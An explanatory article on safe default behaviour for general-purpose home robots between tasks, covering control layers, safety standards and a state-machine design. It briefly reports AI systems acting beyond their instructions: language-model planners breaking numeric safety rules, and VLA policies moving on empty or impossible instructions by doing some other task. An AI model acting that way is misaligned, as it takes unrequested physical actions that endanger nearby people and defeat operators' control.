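# Specifying safe default behaviour for a general-purpose robot between assigned tasks

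## What "between tasks" means for a general-purpose robot

A general-purpose robot has control software that can carry out many different tasks on request, such as loading a dishwasher, fetching a mug or wiping a table. Its default behaviour is what it does when no valid instruction determines its action, either because nobody has asked for anything or because the last request is complete, withdrawn, garbled or impossible. The robot is still powered and among people during those gaps, so someone has to specify what it does.

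Suppose a wheeled robot with two arms is standing by the counter in a home kitchen. Its grippers are empty and no one wants anything from it, so standing still is plainly right. Later, it is carrying a glass jug of hot water to the table when someone calls "stop". Here the right response is less clear. If the robot freezes, it holds hot water in the air next to a person, but if it sets the jug down first, it keeps moving after someone has said stop. Later still, one arm is halfway to a mug on the shelf when the same person asks for the colander instead. The robot has to deal with the half-finished reach before it can begin another.

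"Between tasks" covers five situations. The robot is idle when it has no task and has left none unfinished. It is interrupted when a person, a fault or a safety device has halted a task partway. It is switching when a new instruction replaces one it has not completed. It is handing over when it passes an object to a person, or passes control of itself to another person or system, such as a remote operator. It is shutting down when it is preparing for its motors to be powered off.

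These situations can coincide, and a default that suits one may be bad when another also applies. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) gave language models a set of rules for running a humanoid robot, including one that below 15% battery the robot must sit down and refuse further movement commands until it has charged. That rule is sensible when the robot's hands are empty, but a robot holding a jug of hot water would sit down with it and then refuse a command to put it on the counter.

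### The layers of the robot

Between a spoken request and a turning motor there are usually four layers of control.

The top layer is a planner, usually a large language model that also accepts images. It breaks a request into short steps and keeps track of them. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a current example from Google DeepMind, in which one model plans and tracks when tasks begin and end while another produces the movements. Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, built a planner called Pigey that never issues a motor command. It has five tools: look, pick, place, run a learned movement model on a short instruction, and declare the job done. After each call it receives a wrist-camera image and a yes-or-no reading, based on gripper width, of whether the gripper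 is holding something. A default for the jug needs this information. But a run ends with the "done" call or when the budget of tool calls runs out, possibly with a cup still in the gripper, and Pigey's published algorithm does not specify what the arm does next.

Below the planner is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a learned model that turns camera images, the robot's own joint readings and a text instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, describe it as a policy that takes in an observation $o_t$ at time $t$ and puts out a series of movements $A_t$:

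$$o_t = (\text{images},\ \text{instruction},\ \text{joint readings}) \;\longmapsto\; A_t = (\text{movement } 1,\ \dots,\ \text{movement } H)$$

The output $A_t$ is an action chunk: a short sequence of $H$ movements that the policy outputs at once and the robot then carries out. Chunks limit the build-up of small errors. They also bridge a gap in speed, because large VLA policies run a few times a second and a robot needs commands tens of times a second. (Some designs fold the planner into the same network, but the movements still come out in chunks.)

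Chunks matter here because a robot can keep executing one after the instruction that produced it has ended. In *RoboQuest* (2026) a chunk is 20 movements, or one second of motion. A robot need not run the whole chunk before the policy takes in fresh sensor data. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) calls the part it runs without that data the "open-loop commitment window". For most of the robots in *π0* (2024) that window was 25 movements at 50 a second, or half a second. For two types of arm it was 16 movements at 20 a second, or 0.8 seconds. If someone says "stop" just after one of these windows opens, and the word reaches the robot only as a new instruction to the policy, the old movement continues for up to 0.8 seconds, plus the time the policy needs to compute a new chunk. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 20 centimetres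 in 0.8 seconds.

Newer systems narrow this gap. With real-time chunking, which Kadam and Parsa also describe, the robot computes the next chunk while the current one runs, and only the movements due before the new chunk is ready stay fixed. The model in *π0.7* (2026) uses a version of this and needs 38 to 127 milliseconds per computation on a data-centre processor. At 50 movements a second, a new instruction cannot change roughly the next two to seven movements. By default, the same robot also keeps moving while a separate, slower model generates an image of its next subgoal.

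The joint controllers come next. Hundreds of times a second or more, they compare each joint's position with the position the latest movement requires, and drive the motors to correct any difference. They have no representation of a jug or a task. The last layer is the safety controller, a separate device that reads an emergency-stop button or a sensor guarding an area, and can halt the robot whatever the other layers output.

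### Where a default can go

An engineer can write a default at any of these layers, with very different results.

Only the planner has the information for a default like "if you are holding something hot, put it on the nearest clear surface", but a language model follows a written rule only most of the time. Bajrami and colleagues ran 40 simulated sessions of 100 commands each, entirely in text, with five numeric rules in the model's instructions (for example, no movement with a person closer than half a metre). Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at or near zero violations, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Newer models have long overtaken these small ones, so the counts are weak evidence about a planner of late 2026, but the spread between models given identical rules is a reason to test each planner separately. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that deterministic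 monitors should enforce hard numeric limits and that language models should handle the judgements that no sensor threshold captures. Google DeepMind's models tend to stop work when a person comes near, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The VLA policy can only acquire a default through training. Engineers can measure how often the policy follows that default, but they cannot identify it by inspecting the model's weights.

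The joint controllers can have a simple default of holding the present position if no new command arrives within a set time. This default is fast and easy to test. However, while a VLA policy is running and its output reaches the controllers, new commands keep arriving, so the timeout won't trigger until something else cuts the policy off. The safety controller can do that reliably, but it cannot distinguish a jug from a sponge, and it can do little more than slow or stop the robot.

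So the layers have to share the job. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a VLA policy that runs on the robot itself, recommends a reasoning model for safety that depends on meaning, low-level controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The card excludes the risks of mobile platforms from the model's current scope because Google DeepMind evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots. The maker of a wheeled kitchen robot would have to address those risks itself.

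### Why a single-purpose machine gets its default almost free

When a dishwasher has no programme running, nothing in it generates movement. Its designers also know what is inside it when it stops, and cutting the power leaves it harmless. In classical machinery safety, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a protective stop removes power and the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. Some machines are exceptions, such as a press with its ram raised, which also needs a brake, but designers can list these exceptions in advance.

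A generalist robot has no such resting point in its software. A VLA policy returns a chunk of actions for every input, including an empty instruction. The chunk depends on the training data, which are mostly recordings of people steering robots through tasks. As Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, each recording begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. This leaves no example that trains the policy to hold, meaning to keep the arm and gripper where they are with the motors powered. All six policies that Jang and colleagues tested in simulation started moving when given an empty instruction.

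Developers had a practical reason to delete the steps without movement. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that every demonstration in one widely used dataset, BridgeData V2, began with a recorded movement of exactly zero. A policy trained on the raw data often predicted zero movement and froze during evaluation. Deleting the first step of each demonstration prevented most of the freezing. The paper also compares OpenVLA with an older model, RT-2-X, which the researchers could not retrain. RT-2-X's most likely action was so often to stay still that they used its second most likely action at every step. The training data in *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) also exclude frames with near-zero movement.

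Keeping the still frames would not have produced a robot that waits properly, though. Each came with a task instruction attached, so a robot trained on them would learn to hesitate during a task. An example of waiting would pair a still arm with a missing or completed task, and ordinary demonstrations aren't set up to record that. Lack of memory makes this worse. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLA policies receive only the present moment as input. A picture of a jug in the gripper can look the same whether the robot is midway to the table or has been standing there since someone said stop.

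### Three physical meanings of "do nothing"

A specification might require the robot to do nothing when it has no valid instruction. If its gripper is holding a jug, "doing nothing" could mean several physical behaviours. Machinery standards classify stops partly by whether and when the power goes off.

Many industrial arms have brakes that clamp the joints when the motors lose power. A lighter arm without brakes sags under its own weight, and a jug of hot water in its gripper tips. Some grippers keep their grip without power and others lose it, so cutting power by default may be harmless on one robot and scald someone on another.

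With the motors on and holding, the jug stays level. But a powered arm can still move if the software fails or a stray command arrives, and it can hold only as long as the battery lasts. "Hold" also needs a definition. Jang and colleagues used two versions in their experiments. An external gate, which decided at the start of an episode whether the policy could act, kept the arm still with the gripper open. A policy they trained to hold was meant to leave the gripper as it was. The difference did no harm in their experiments because the episodes began with an empty gripper, but the first version would make the robot drop the jug.

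A two-legged robot must constantly correct its balance to stand still. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, so its safe condition depends on working software, a problem Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". The emergency stop must therefore be a controller itself. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), it brings the robot to a stable posture, which it can do reliably only from certain starting conditions. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds that forcing an upright stop during a fast run or a sharp turn can be worse than a controlled fall. Its learned method achieved a 96.4% stop success rate over 179,650 simulated starting conditions. The kitchen robot avoids this problem as long as its wheeled base stays upright without active balancing.

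### Terms from safety engineering

Engineers choose among these behaviours by carrying out a risk assessment. They list the ways the robot could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each injury is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. For the jug, the list includes scalds, cuts from broken glass, and a person walking into an outstretched arm. Holding the jug for ten seconds may be fine in an empty kitchen, but it is not fine with a toddler underneath.

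A safe state is one in which the robot poses an acceptably low risk and can remain until someone intervenes. A robot holding a jug at shoulder height may pose little risk now, but it is not in a safe state, because its arm cannot stay there once the battery runs down. If it puts the jug on the counter and folds its arm, it can stay that way overnight.

A safety function is a control-system function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so engineers build it to a stated reliability. Ding and colleagues give a complete example for a humanoid in a factory cell. If someone crosses a light curtain (a row of beams guarding the open side) or presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a balanced standstill, and the system must not let it move again until a person resets it by hand. They use an industrial emergency-stop design as a reference, in which the part that evaluates the signal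 has a calculated rate of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 200 million hours. They could not give such a figure for the humanoid's own response to the stop signal. They also left the robot's laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or its independence from the rest of the system, so it does not count as a safety function even if it works well every day.

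The same goes for the planner in Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, which stops a humanoid when a person is near and automatically resumes work once the area is clear. That restart would not be allowed in the factory cell.

These terms belong to functional safety, which *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. That description fits awkwardly when a learned policy makes a robot reach for a bowl nobody asked for, because no part has broken and there may be no line of code to correct.

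### Terms from machine learning

In machine learning, "state" has a wider meaning than in "safe state" and covers everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. An observation is the part of the state that the sensors capture. The temperature of the water in a jug is part of the state, but the observation $o_t$ of a typical VLA policy contains only images, joint readings and the instruction, so the policy may not be able to distinguish hot water from cold. A default for a full jug therefore has to allow for hot water unless another part of the system has recorded the temperature.

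An action is whatever the system can choose at one step, and a policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Both words apply at more than one layer. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), the planner is a policy whose actions are sentences. The VLA policy below it runs at a different rate and turns each sentence into movements. The meaning of "no action" therefore depends on the layer. When the planner outputs nothing new, the arm keeps working on the planner's last sentence.

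A reward is a number that scores what happened at each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that the total tends to rise. VLA policies learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, but developers increasingly add reinforcement learning afterwards. Kadam and Parsa report that one such method, applied to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, more than doubled the rate of work on the hardest of these tasks and roughly halved the failures. The reward's omissions therefore matter. If the reward is 1 when a jug is on the table and 0 otherwise, a robot that obeys "stop" gets no reward while it stands still, and spilling water on the way does not lower its score.

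## Which safety standards and laws apply

The law limits which defaults the maker of a kitchen robot can choose. In the European Union, a machine must meet legal safety requirements before anyone may sell it, including rules on unexpected starts, stopping and falling loads. The law is general, so makers use technical standards for the details. Most robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Following them is voluntary, but it is the usual way to show that a machine meets the law.

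### Finding the rules for a particular robot

Which standards apply depends on where the robot works, who may come near it, and whether it stays upright when it loses power, not on its appearance. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French summary of a guide for industrial buyers, points out that the same humanoid can fall under one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot.

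| | Workplace closed to the public, working adults only | Home, shop or other place open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays upright without power** | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (2025) | ISO 13482 (2014 edition, revision pending) |
| **Must keep balancing to stay upright** | ISO 25785-1 (draft) | ISO 13482 (2014 edition, revision pending) |

The kitchen robot belongs in the top right cell because its wheels keep it upright without active control and the people around it may be toddlers, guests or grandparents. If a company puts the robot in a warehouse that admits only its own staff, the robot moves to the top left. If the company then gives it a base that balances on two wheels, the robot moves to the bottom left.

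The arms and the VLA policy may be identical in all these cases. The draft revision of ISO 13482 covers a robot with multiple intended uses if any of them is within its scope, so a maker who sells one model for several uses can't just pick the most convenient cell.

### The robot in a warehouse

ISO 10218 has two parts, both revised in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, which counts as partly completed machinery. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including the gripper and the surrounding equipment. Both parts assume that the people near the robot are working adults. The published scope of Part 1 excludes, for example, service robots and consumer products.

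Part 1 covers in detail a robot that is powered but not working. It has separate clauses on position holding, loss of power, protection from unexpected start-up, status indication, and moving the arm without drive power. It distinguishes emergency, protective and normal stops. It also has clauses on the restart interlock, which prevents motion after a stop until someone deliberately resets and starts the robot, and on monitored standstill, a safety function that stops a powered, motionless robot if it moves. An engineer who wants the warehouse robot to wait with its motors on can therefore start from monitored standstill, which is already an established safety function.

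Part 2 takes the task into account. The 2025 revision moved the emphasis from the robot system to the "robot application", which includes the workpieces, the task program and the intended tasks. ISO made this change because similar applications can carry very different risks. The introduction contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, much like the contrast between a jug of hot water and a sponge. This approach works well in a warehouse, where the company that installs the robot knows the maximum weight of the parcels it will carry and can check whether "hold the parcel where it is" is an acceptable default for all of them.

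Mobile robots need further rules. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on an American series of safety standards for industrial mobile robots. The newest part, R15.08-3-2026, sets out the responsibilities of companies that use these robots. Those responsibilities matter between tasks because the warehouse operator often decides where a robot waits, and a robot that would be safe in a marked bay may be a hazard in front of a fire door.

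### The robot in a kitchen

ISO 13482 is the safety standard for robots that operate among the general public. The current edition, from 2014, covers "personal care robots". ISO's draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens this to service robots in both personal and professional use. National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024. According to its foreword, the main changes are a new structure, the removal of clauses on robots that carry people, fuller treatment of wearable robots, and new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts.

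Several clauses in the draft bear directly on the time between tasks:

- **4.3, start-up and restart of regular operation**
- **4.12, autonomous decisions and actions**
- **4.13, awareness of robots by humans**
- **6.2 and 6.3, stopping, and start and restart interlocks**
- **6.14, operational modes** (autonomous, semi-autonomous, manual and maintenance)

The foreword lists none of these among the changes. The 2014 edition already covered incorrect autonomous decisions and people failing to notice a robot, so a maker working to that edition has to consider both.

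Clauses 4.3, 4.12 and 4.13 each cover safer design first, then safeguards, then information for the user, and finally verification. For a robot standing silently in a dark kitchen at night, the maker might follow the clause on awareness by first choosing a parking posture with no arm sticking out, then adding a light, and only then putting a warning in the manual. The draft also has clauses relevant to the jug, on power failure, extreme temperatures and instability while carrying loads.

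The most useful text for an idle robot is the definition of "autonomous mode" as the mode in which a robot accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention. The example given is "A service robot waiting for an interaction (a command)." A kitchen robot waiting for a command is therefore already operating autonomously, and its maker must still meet the requirements for that mode. The definition fits a little awkwardly because an idle general-purpose robot has no assigned mission unless waiting counts as one, and the example makes sense only if it does.

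The scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so it covers a scald but probably not a ruined tablecloth. According to a footnote to the list of supporting standards, some of their figures may not suit the intended users, "especially elderly people and children". One of the standards with that footnote covers how far a safeguard must be from a hazard, given how fast people approach, so the maker of a kitchen robot cannot assume that a distance used in factories will protect a toddler.

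The revision still seems to be unpublished, although some online guides describe the standard as updated in late 2025. ISO's catalogue entry for the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, lists it as "Not Published", with the approval stage starting on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed the draft in that stage in June 2026. Le Fil Robotique described it as unpublished on 21 September, and no published edition had appeared by early December. The confusion may come from ISO's catalogue entry for the European version, *Robotics* (2024), which gives a publication date of 22 March 2026, presumably a planned one, beside the words "Not Published". For now, a maker has to work to the 2014 edition and can use the draft only as a guide to what is coming.

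In the United States and Canada, the nearest counterpart to ISO 13482 is UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL. It covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots for consumer and commercial use, and addresses hazards from electricity, fire and moving parts. A maker selling the kitchen robot on both sides of the Atlantic would probably have to work with both standards.

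### Robots that have to balance

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 focuses on robots that fall over when their power is cut, and ISO is writing a separate standard for such robots in industry. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to remain balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. It applies to the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover the robot's integration into a workplace.

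By June 2026 the draft had reached consultation within the committee. ISO standards normally then go through a wider enquiry and final approval, so publication is unlikely to be soon. Le Fil Robotique found no announced publication date in September.

The draft excludes non-industrial use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A walking humanoid sold for home use therefore falls under a standard that was not written mainly for robots that have to keep balancing. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on stability control, which is some help.

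ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to factory and home robots. Its working draft from April 2026, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, defines service robots as ones that people of "any age or ability" can use. If ISO succeeds, a maker could write some defaults once for both markets, but the work is still at an early stage.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive stays in force until then. Le Fil Robotique notes that changes to the EU AI Act's timetable do not postpone this date. *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), a presentation by INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, gives the regulation's publication date as 29 June 2023 and lists new requirements on cybersecurity and autonomous mobile machinery.

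Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential safety requirements, and section 1.2.1 covers control systems. Some of the requirements in that section are carried over from the Directive and apply to all machines. A machine must not start unexpectedly. Nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given the stop command. No moving part or object the machine is holding may fall or fly off.

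These points rule out some defaults for the jug. Cutting the power is unacceptable if the gripper then opens, and so is letting the planner override the stop button to finish pouring. Holding the jug motionless meets both requirements, at least until the battery runs low.

The Regulation adds a rule for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The meaning is clear enough for a welding robot, but for a generalist robot, different readings of "defined task" lead to very different defaults.

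If the defined task is whatever someone has just asked for, the robot has no task between requests, and any movement it makes then goes beyond the defined task. This would forbid a VLA policy from reaching for a bowl nobody mentioned, which is what most people would want, but it would also forbid the robot from putting the jug down after the person who asked for it has withdrawn the request.

Suppose instead that the defined task is the robot's entire advertised purpose, such as "household chores". The robot may then put the jug down. Tidying bowls is also a household chore, so the robot may reach for the bowl too, and the rule no longer excludes much.

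A more workable reading is that the maker defines the tasks, including the defaults, in the technical documentation. "With no request and empty grippers, stay parked with both arms folded" is a task with a very small movement space. "With no request and an object in the gripper, lower it onto the nearest clear surface" is a task with a larger one. Lowering the jug then falls within the defined tasks, while reaching unprompted for the bowl does not. This interpretation has no official backing so far, but it gives the rule some force without forbidding sensible behaviour.

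It is also unclear whether the rule covers a VLA policy. The Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, according to Cristal Standards (2025), an industry blog and so a weak source on a point of law. One could argue that a policy whose weights stay fixed after sale does not evolve, or that any behaviour learned in training qualifies. A policy that its maker retrains and updates every month is harder still to exclude. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a law review article, describes the Regulation as a "limited and conservative" response to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a law on smart robots, so these gaps are not surprising. A cautious maker would assume that the rule applies.

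According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, the Regulation uses two properties to identify the AI systems that a notified body must certify: self-evolving behaviour, and the use of machine learning to ensure a safety function. (A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products.) This gives makers a practical reason to keep learned models out of safety functions. If a learned person-detector is the only thing that stops the arm when a child comes close, it performs a safety function and may need that certification. Makers can instead use a conventional laser scanner to stop the arm and add the learned model as a supplement.

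The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives already cover. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is probably excluded. It is much less clear whether a two-armed robot that carries hot water counts as a household appliance, so a maker should settle the point early with a lawyer or a notified body. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex relating its clauses to the Regulation, which suggests that its drafters expected the Regulation to cover at least some service robots.

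### China's standards for humanoids

China's first national standards for humanoid robots mostly set minimum abilities. The government approved six in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. The financial news site 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) lists five parts on technical requirements (general principles, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and manipulation) and a sixth standard on simulation test platforms. It describes the parts on motion control and manipulation as recommended standards, meaning they are voluntary. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the number of the perception part as GB/T 48317.2-2026, and the "T" marks it as recommended too.

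A kitchen robot on wheels might count as a humanoid. One company that helped draft the standards sells a wheeled model that it calls a humanoid.

The Beijing Daily interviewed E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, for 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). One example in the article is a robot that picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to a seated person, which is close to the jug. The article's figures include:

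- a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people
- a success rate of at least 90% when grasping rigid objects with one arm, and 85% for objects that deform or break easily
- an update of the robot's own joint and posture data at least 200 times a second

E Lei describes these figures as a minimum. An 85% success rate with fragile objects still permits about one failed grasp in seven, and a default has to specify what the robot does after a failed grasp. None of the figures in the interview concerns a robot that has no task. The speed limit comes closest, since it would also apply to a robot driving back to its parking place past someone at the stove.

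Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write those standards by 2028, including standards on safety governance, ethical requirements and social-impact assessment.

### Do task-based standards fit a robot without a fixed task?

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision of ISO 13482 as it applies to homes. Lee accepts that the revision addresses hazards, risk assessment and different scenarios of use, but objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanism for the complexities of collaboration between people and robots.

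Part of this goes too far. Laws and market inspectors provide enforcement, which no ISO standard can do. The 2024 draft also has a subclause on verification for most of its hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. But Lee is right that some behaviour between tasks does not fit into a list of hazards. Examples include how close an idle robot may stand to someone who is cooking, how long it may wait behind a person before moving into view, and whether it should back away when a child approaches or stay put because a sudden movement might be worse. The clause headings of ISO 13482 give makers no numbers for these decisions.

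HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey for a working group that wants to write technical specifications for distance, touch, gaze, gesture and timing. The group is still gathering expert input, so usable test methods will not be ready soon.

A broader objection is that the standards assume somebody knows the robot's task. ISO 10218-2 does so explicitly, since its definition of an application includes the task program. ISO 13482 does so implicitly, since according to its 2024 draft the risks vary with a robot's purpose and with how people install, program and operate it. In a home, the owner can give the robot a new purpose with each request, and no installer reassesses the risks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly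 than the technology was advancing. Few of the studies dealt with standards compared with the number that dealt with physical safety.

The standards' focus on specific tasks is partly justified. ISO 10218 has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a knife, so a certificate for the arm alone would mislead its buyers, even if the standard were less specific about tasks. Roberta Nelson Shea, who convenes the ISO working group behind the revision of ISO 10218, stresses in Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* that the standards have wide international acceptance and that the new edition makes it easier for companies to integrate robots with confidence.

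Both sides have a point, but the disagreement matters less between tasks than during them. The maker wrote the robot's behaviours between tasks, so it can list them all, even though it can't list everything an owner will ask for. Parking with folded arms is a known application with a known movement space, and an engineer can assess it much as the warehouse installer assesses a parcel. Whatever the last task left in the gripper is harder to assess, and the maker has to assume it is the worst plausible object.

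## Writing down the robot's states and the default in each

The maker can set out the robot's behaviours between tasks in a table and check the table for gaps. The table has one row for each state the robot can be in, and each row needs five entries:

- **entry conditions** that the robot's sensors or software can measure
- **permitted actions**, with everything else forbidden
- **a time limit**
- **exit conditions**
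- **the next state** if the limit passes

Entry conditions are hard to write because they depend on what the robot can detect. It may be unable to sense heat, so the row for the jug has to start from "the gripper is not empty". A planner can add some detail for the default to use. Pigey, the planner that Galanti and colleagues built, keeps a running record of what the gripper holds and which objects the robot has already placed. Its tools also report why a step failed, for example because the object was out of reach.

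Time limits matter because few states stay harmless indefinitely. Without a time limit, a robot that asks where to put a jug and gets no answer will stand there until its battery runs out.

Engineers call this kind of table a finite state machine. It consists of a finite set of states $S$, a set of events $E$, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of current state and event:

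$$\delta : S \times E \to S$$

A time limit is also an event, so one entry might be $\delta(\text{holding the jug},\ \text{10 seconds pass}) = \text{setting down}$. The machine is in exactly one state at a time, and the same event can have different results in different states.

This helps because a single camera image is often ambiguous. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of an empty bowl on a desk. Its owner may be about to eat and want cereal, or may have finished and want the bowl cleared. Their system stored one user's morning routine as a state machine, with phases such as preparing breakfast and eating it. Over a five-day test, its predictions of what help the user needed kept improving, while the predictions of a version that used a flat list of rules levelled off early.

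However, Lee and colleagues used the state machine only as text to guide a language model. A table of defaults needs ordinary software that tracks the current state and blocks any action that state's row does not permit. Their system also revises its rules after each day, using that day's video. This suits breakfast habits, but revising safety defaults this way would make the robot's risk assessment out of date overnight.

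### A table for the kitchen robot

The times and distances below are placeholders, which the maker would replace after a risk assessment. The owner chooses the parking place, which has a charger, when setting up the robot.

| State | Starts when | The robot may | Limit | Ends when | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Idle, hands empty** | No valid instruction; gripper empty | Keep its arms still, listen, answer | 2 min | An executable instruction arrives | Row 4 |
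| **2. Idle, holding the jug** | No valid instruction; gripper not empty | Keep the jug level, ask where to put it | 10 s | An executable instruction arrives, or someone takes the jug | Row 3 |
| **3. Setting down** | Row 2, 7 or 8 leads here | Lower the jug slowly onto a clear surface within reach | 30 s | The jug is standing and the gripper is empty (go to row 1) | Row 9 |
| **4. Parking** | Row 1, 7 or 8 leads here | Fold its arms and drive slowly to the parking place | 3 min | It arrives (go to row 5) | Row 9 |
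| **5. Parked** | It reaches the parking place | Hold with arms folded, charge | None | An executable instruction arrives | – |
| **6. Person in its path** | Someone comes within 1 m of where the arm or base is about to move | Stop, keep any load level, speak | 30 s | The path stays clear for 3 s (resume the earlier row) | Row 2 if holding something, otherwise row 1 |
| **7. Connection lost** | The signal drops for 5 s while the robot is not parked | Hold, start nothing new | 10 s | The signal returns and someone confirms the instruction | Row 3 if holding something, otherwise row 4 |
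| **8. Low battery** | The remaining charge only just covers setting down, parking and a reserve | Refuse new tasks and explain why | 5 s | Someone plugs it in | Row 3 if holding something, otherwise row 4 |
| **9. Calling for help** | Another row leads here, the robot touches something unexpectedly, or its cameras fail | Hold, flash a light, sound an alarm, send a message | None | A person checks the robot and resets it | – |

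Several rows can apply at once, for instance when the battery runs low as a child walks past. The robot can be in only one state at a time, so the maker has to rank the rows. Here row 9 comes first, then row 6, row 8 and row 7. A robot that restarts after a power cut may still be holding a jug, so its starting state should be row 2 unless the gripper sensor reads empty.

The states in rows 1, 2 and 5 end with an "executable" instruction because receiving an instruction doesn't mean the robot can carry it out. Jang and colleagues gave two policies instructions that no robot could carry out in the scene, such as painting a cabinet red. Neither policy ever held still. One completed some other task in 61% of simulated episodes, and the other did so in 73%.

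In row 9, if the robot calls for help while holding the jug and nobody comes, its battery will eventually run out. Whether the jug then falls depends on the arm's brakes and the type of gripper, which no software can fix. Row 9 therefore implies a hardware requirement, which is a good reason to write the table before choosing the arm.

### Checking the table with temporal logic

Every row above either has a time limit or is meant to last, and every time limit leads to another row. The robot can still get stuck in a loop, however. Suppose it is holding the jug of hot water with no instruction, and someone is leaning on the counter next to the only clear surface. After ten seconds in row 2, the robot moves to row 3 and starts to lower the jug. The person is too close, so it moves to row 6 and stops. Thirty seconds later it returns to row 2. The robot can repeat this loop, still holding the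 jug, for as long as the person stays there.

Reading the rows one at a time will not reveal this, because the fault lies in the path between them. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about such paths. A suitable rule here is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((h \wedge \neg i) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 120}\,(\neg h \vee i \vee c)\big)$$

where $h$ means that the gripper is holding something, $i$ that the robot has a valid instruction, and $c$ that it is calling for help. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{\le 120}$ means "at some point in the next 120 seconds". The other symbols are "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$). In plain English: whenever the robot is holding something without a valid instruction, then within two minutes it must have an empty gripper, have a valid instruction or be calling for help.

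A model checker, a program that explores the possible paths through a state machine, would find the loop and report it as a violation. Adding a second timer fixes the loop. This timer starts when the robot is first left holding something without an instruction, keeps running as the robot moves between rows, and sends the robot to row 9 after two minutes.

The check covers only the table, though. If the gripper sensor reads "empty" while the gripper still holds the jug, $h$ is false and the robot satisfies the rule.

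### What each default risks

The table uses three of the four obvious defaults and leaves out powering down. They compare as follows.

| Default | What it risks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | The load stays in the air, the battery drains, and the robot may be in the way | Motors and joint controllers |
| **Put the load down and hold** | The arm moves near people after the task has ended; the jug may end up on a hot hob or within a child's reach | The above, plus cameras and a clear surface |
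| **Withdraw to a parking place** | The base may hit or trip someone, or spill a load it is still carrying | The above, plus wheels, a map and a free route |
| **Dock and power down** | Arms without brakes sag; the robot can no longer respond to a fire alarm, call for help or move aside | The above, plus a working dock and empty grippers |

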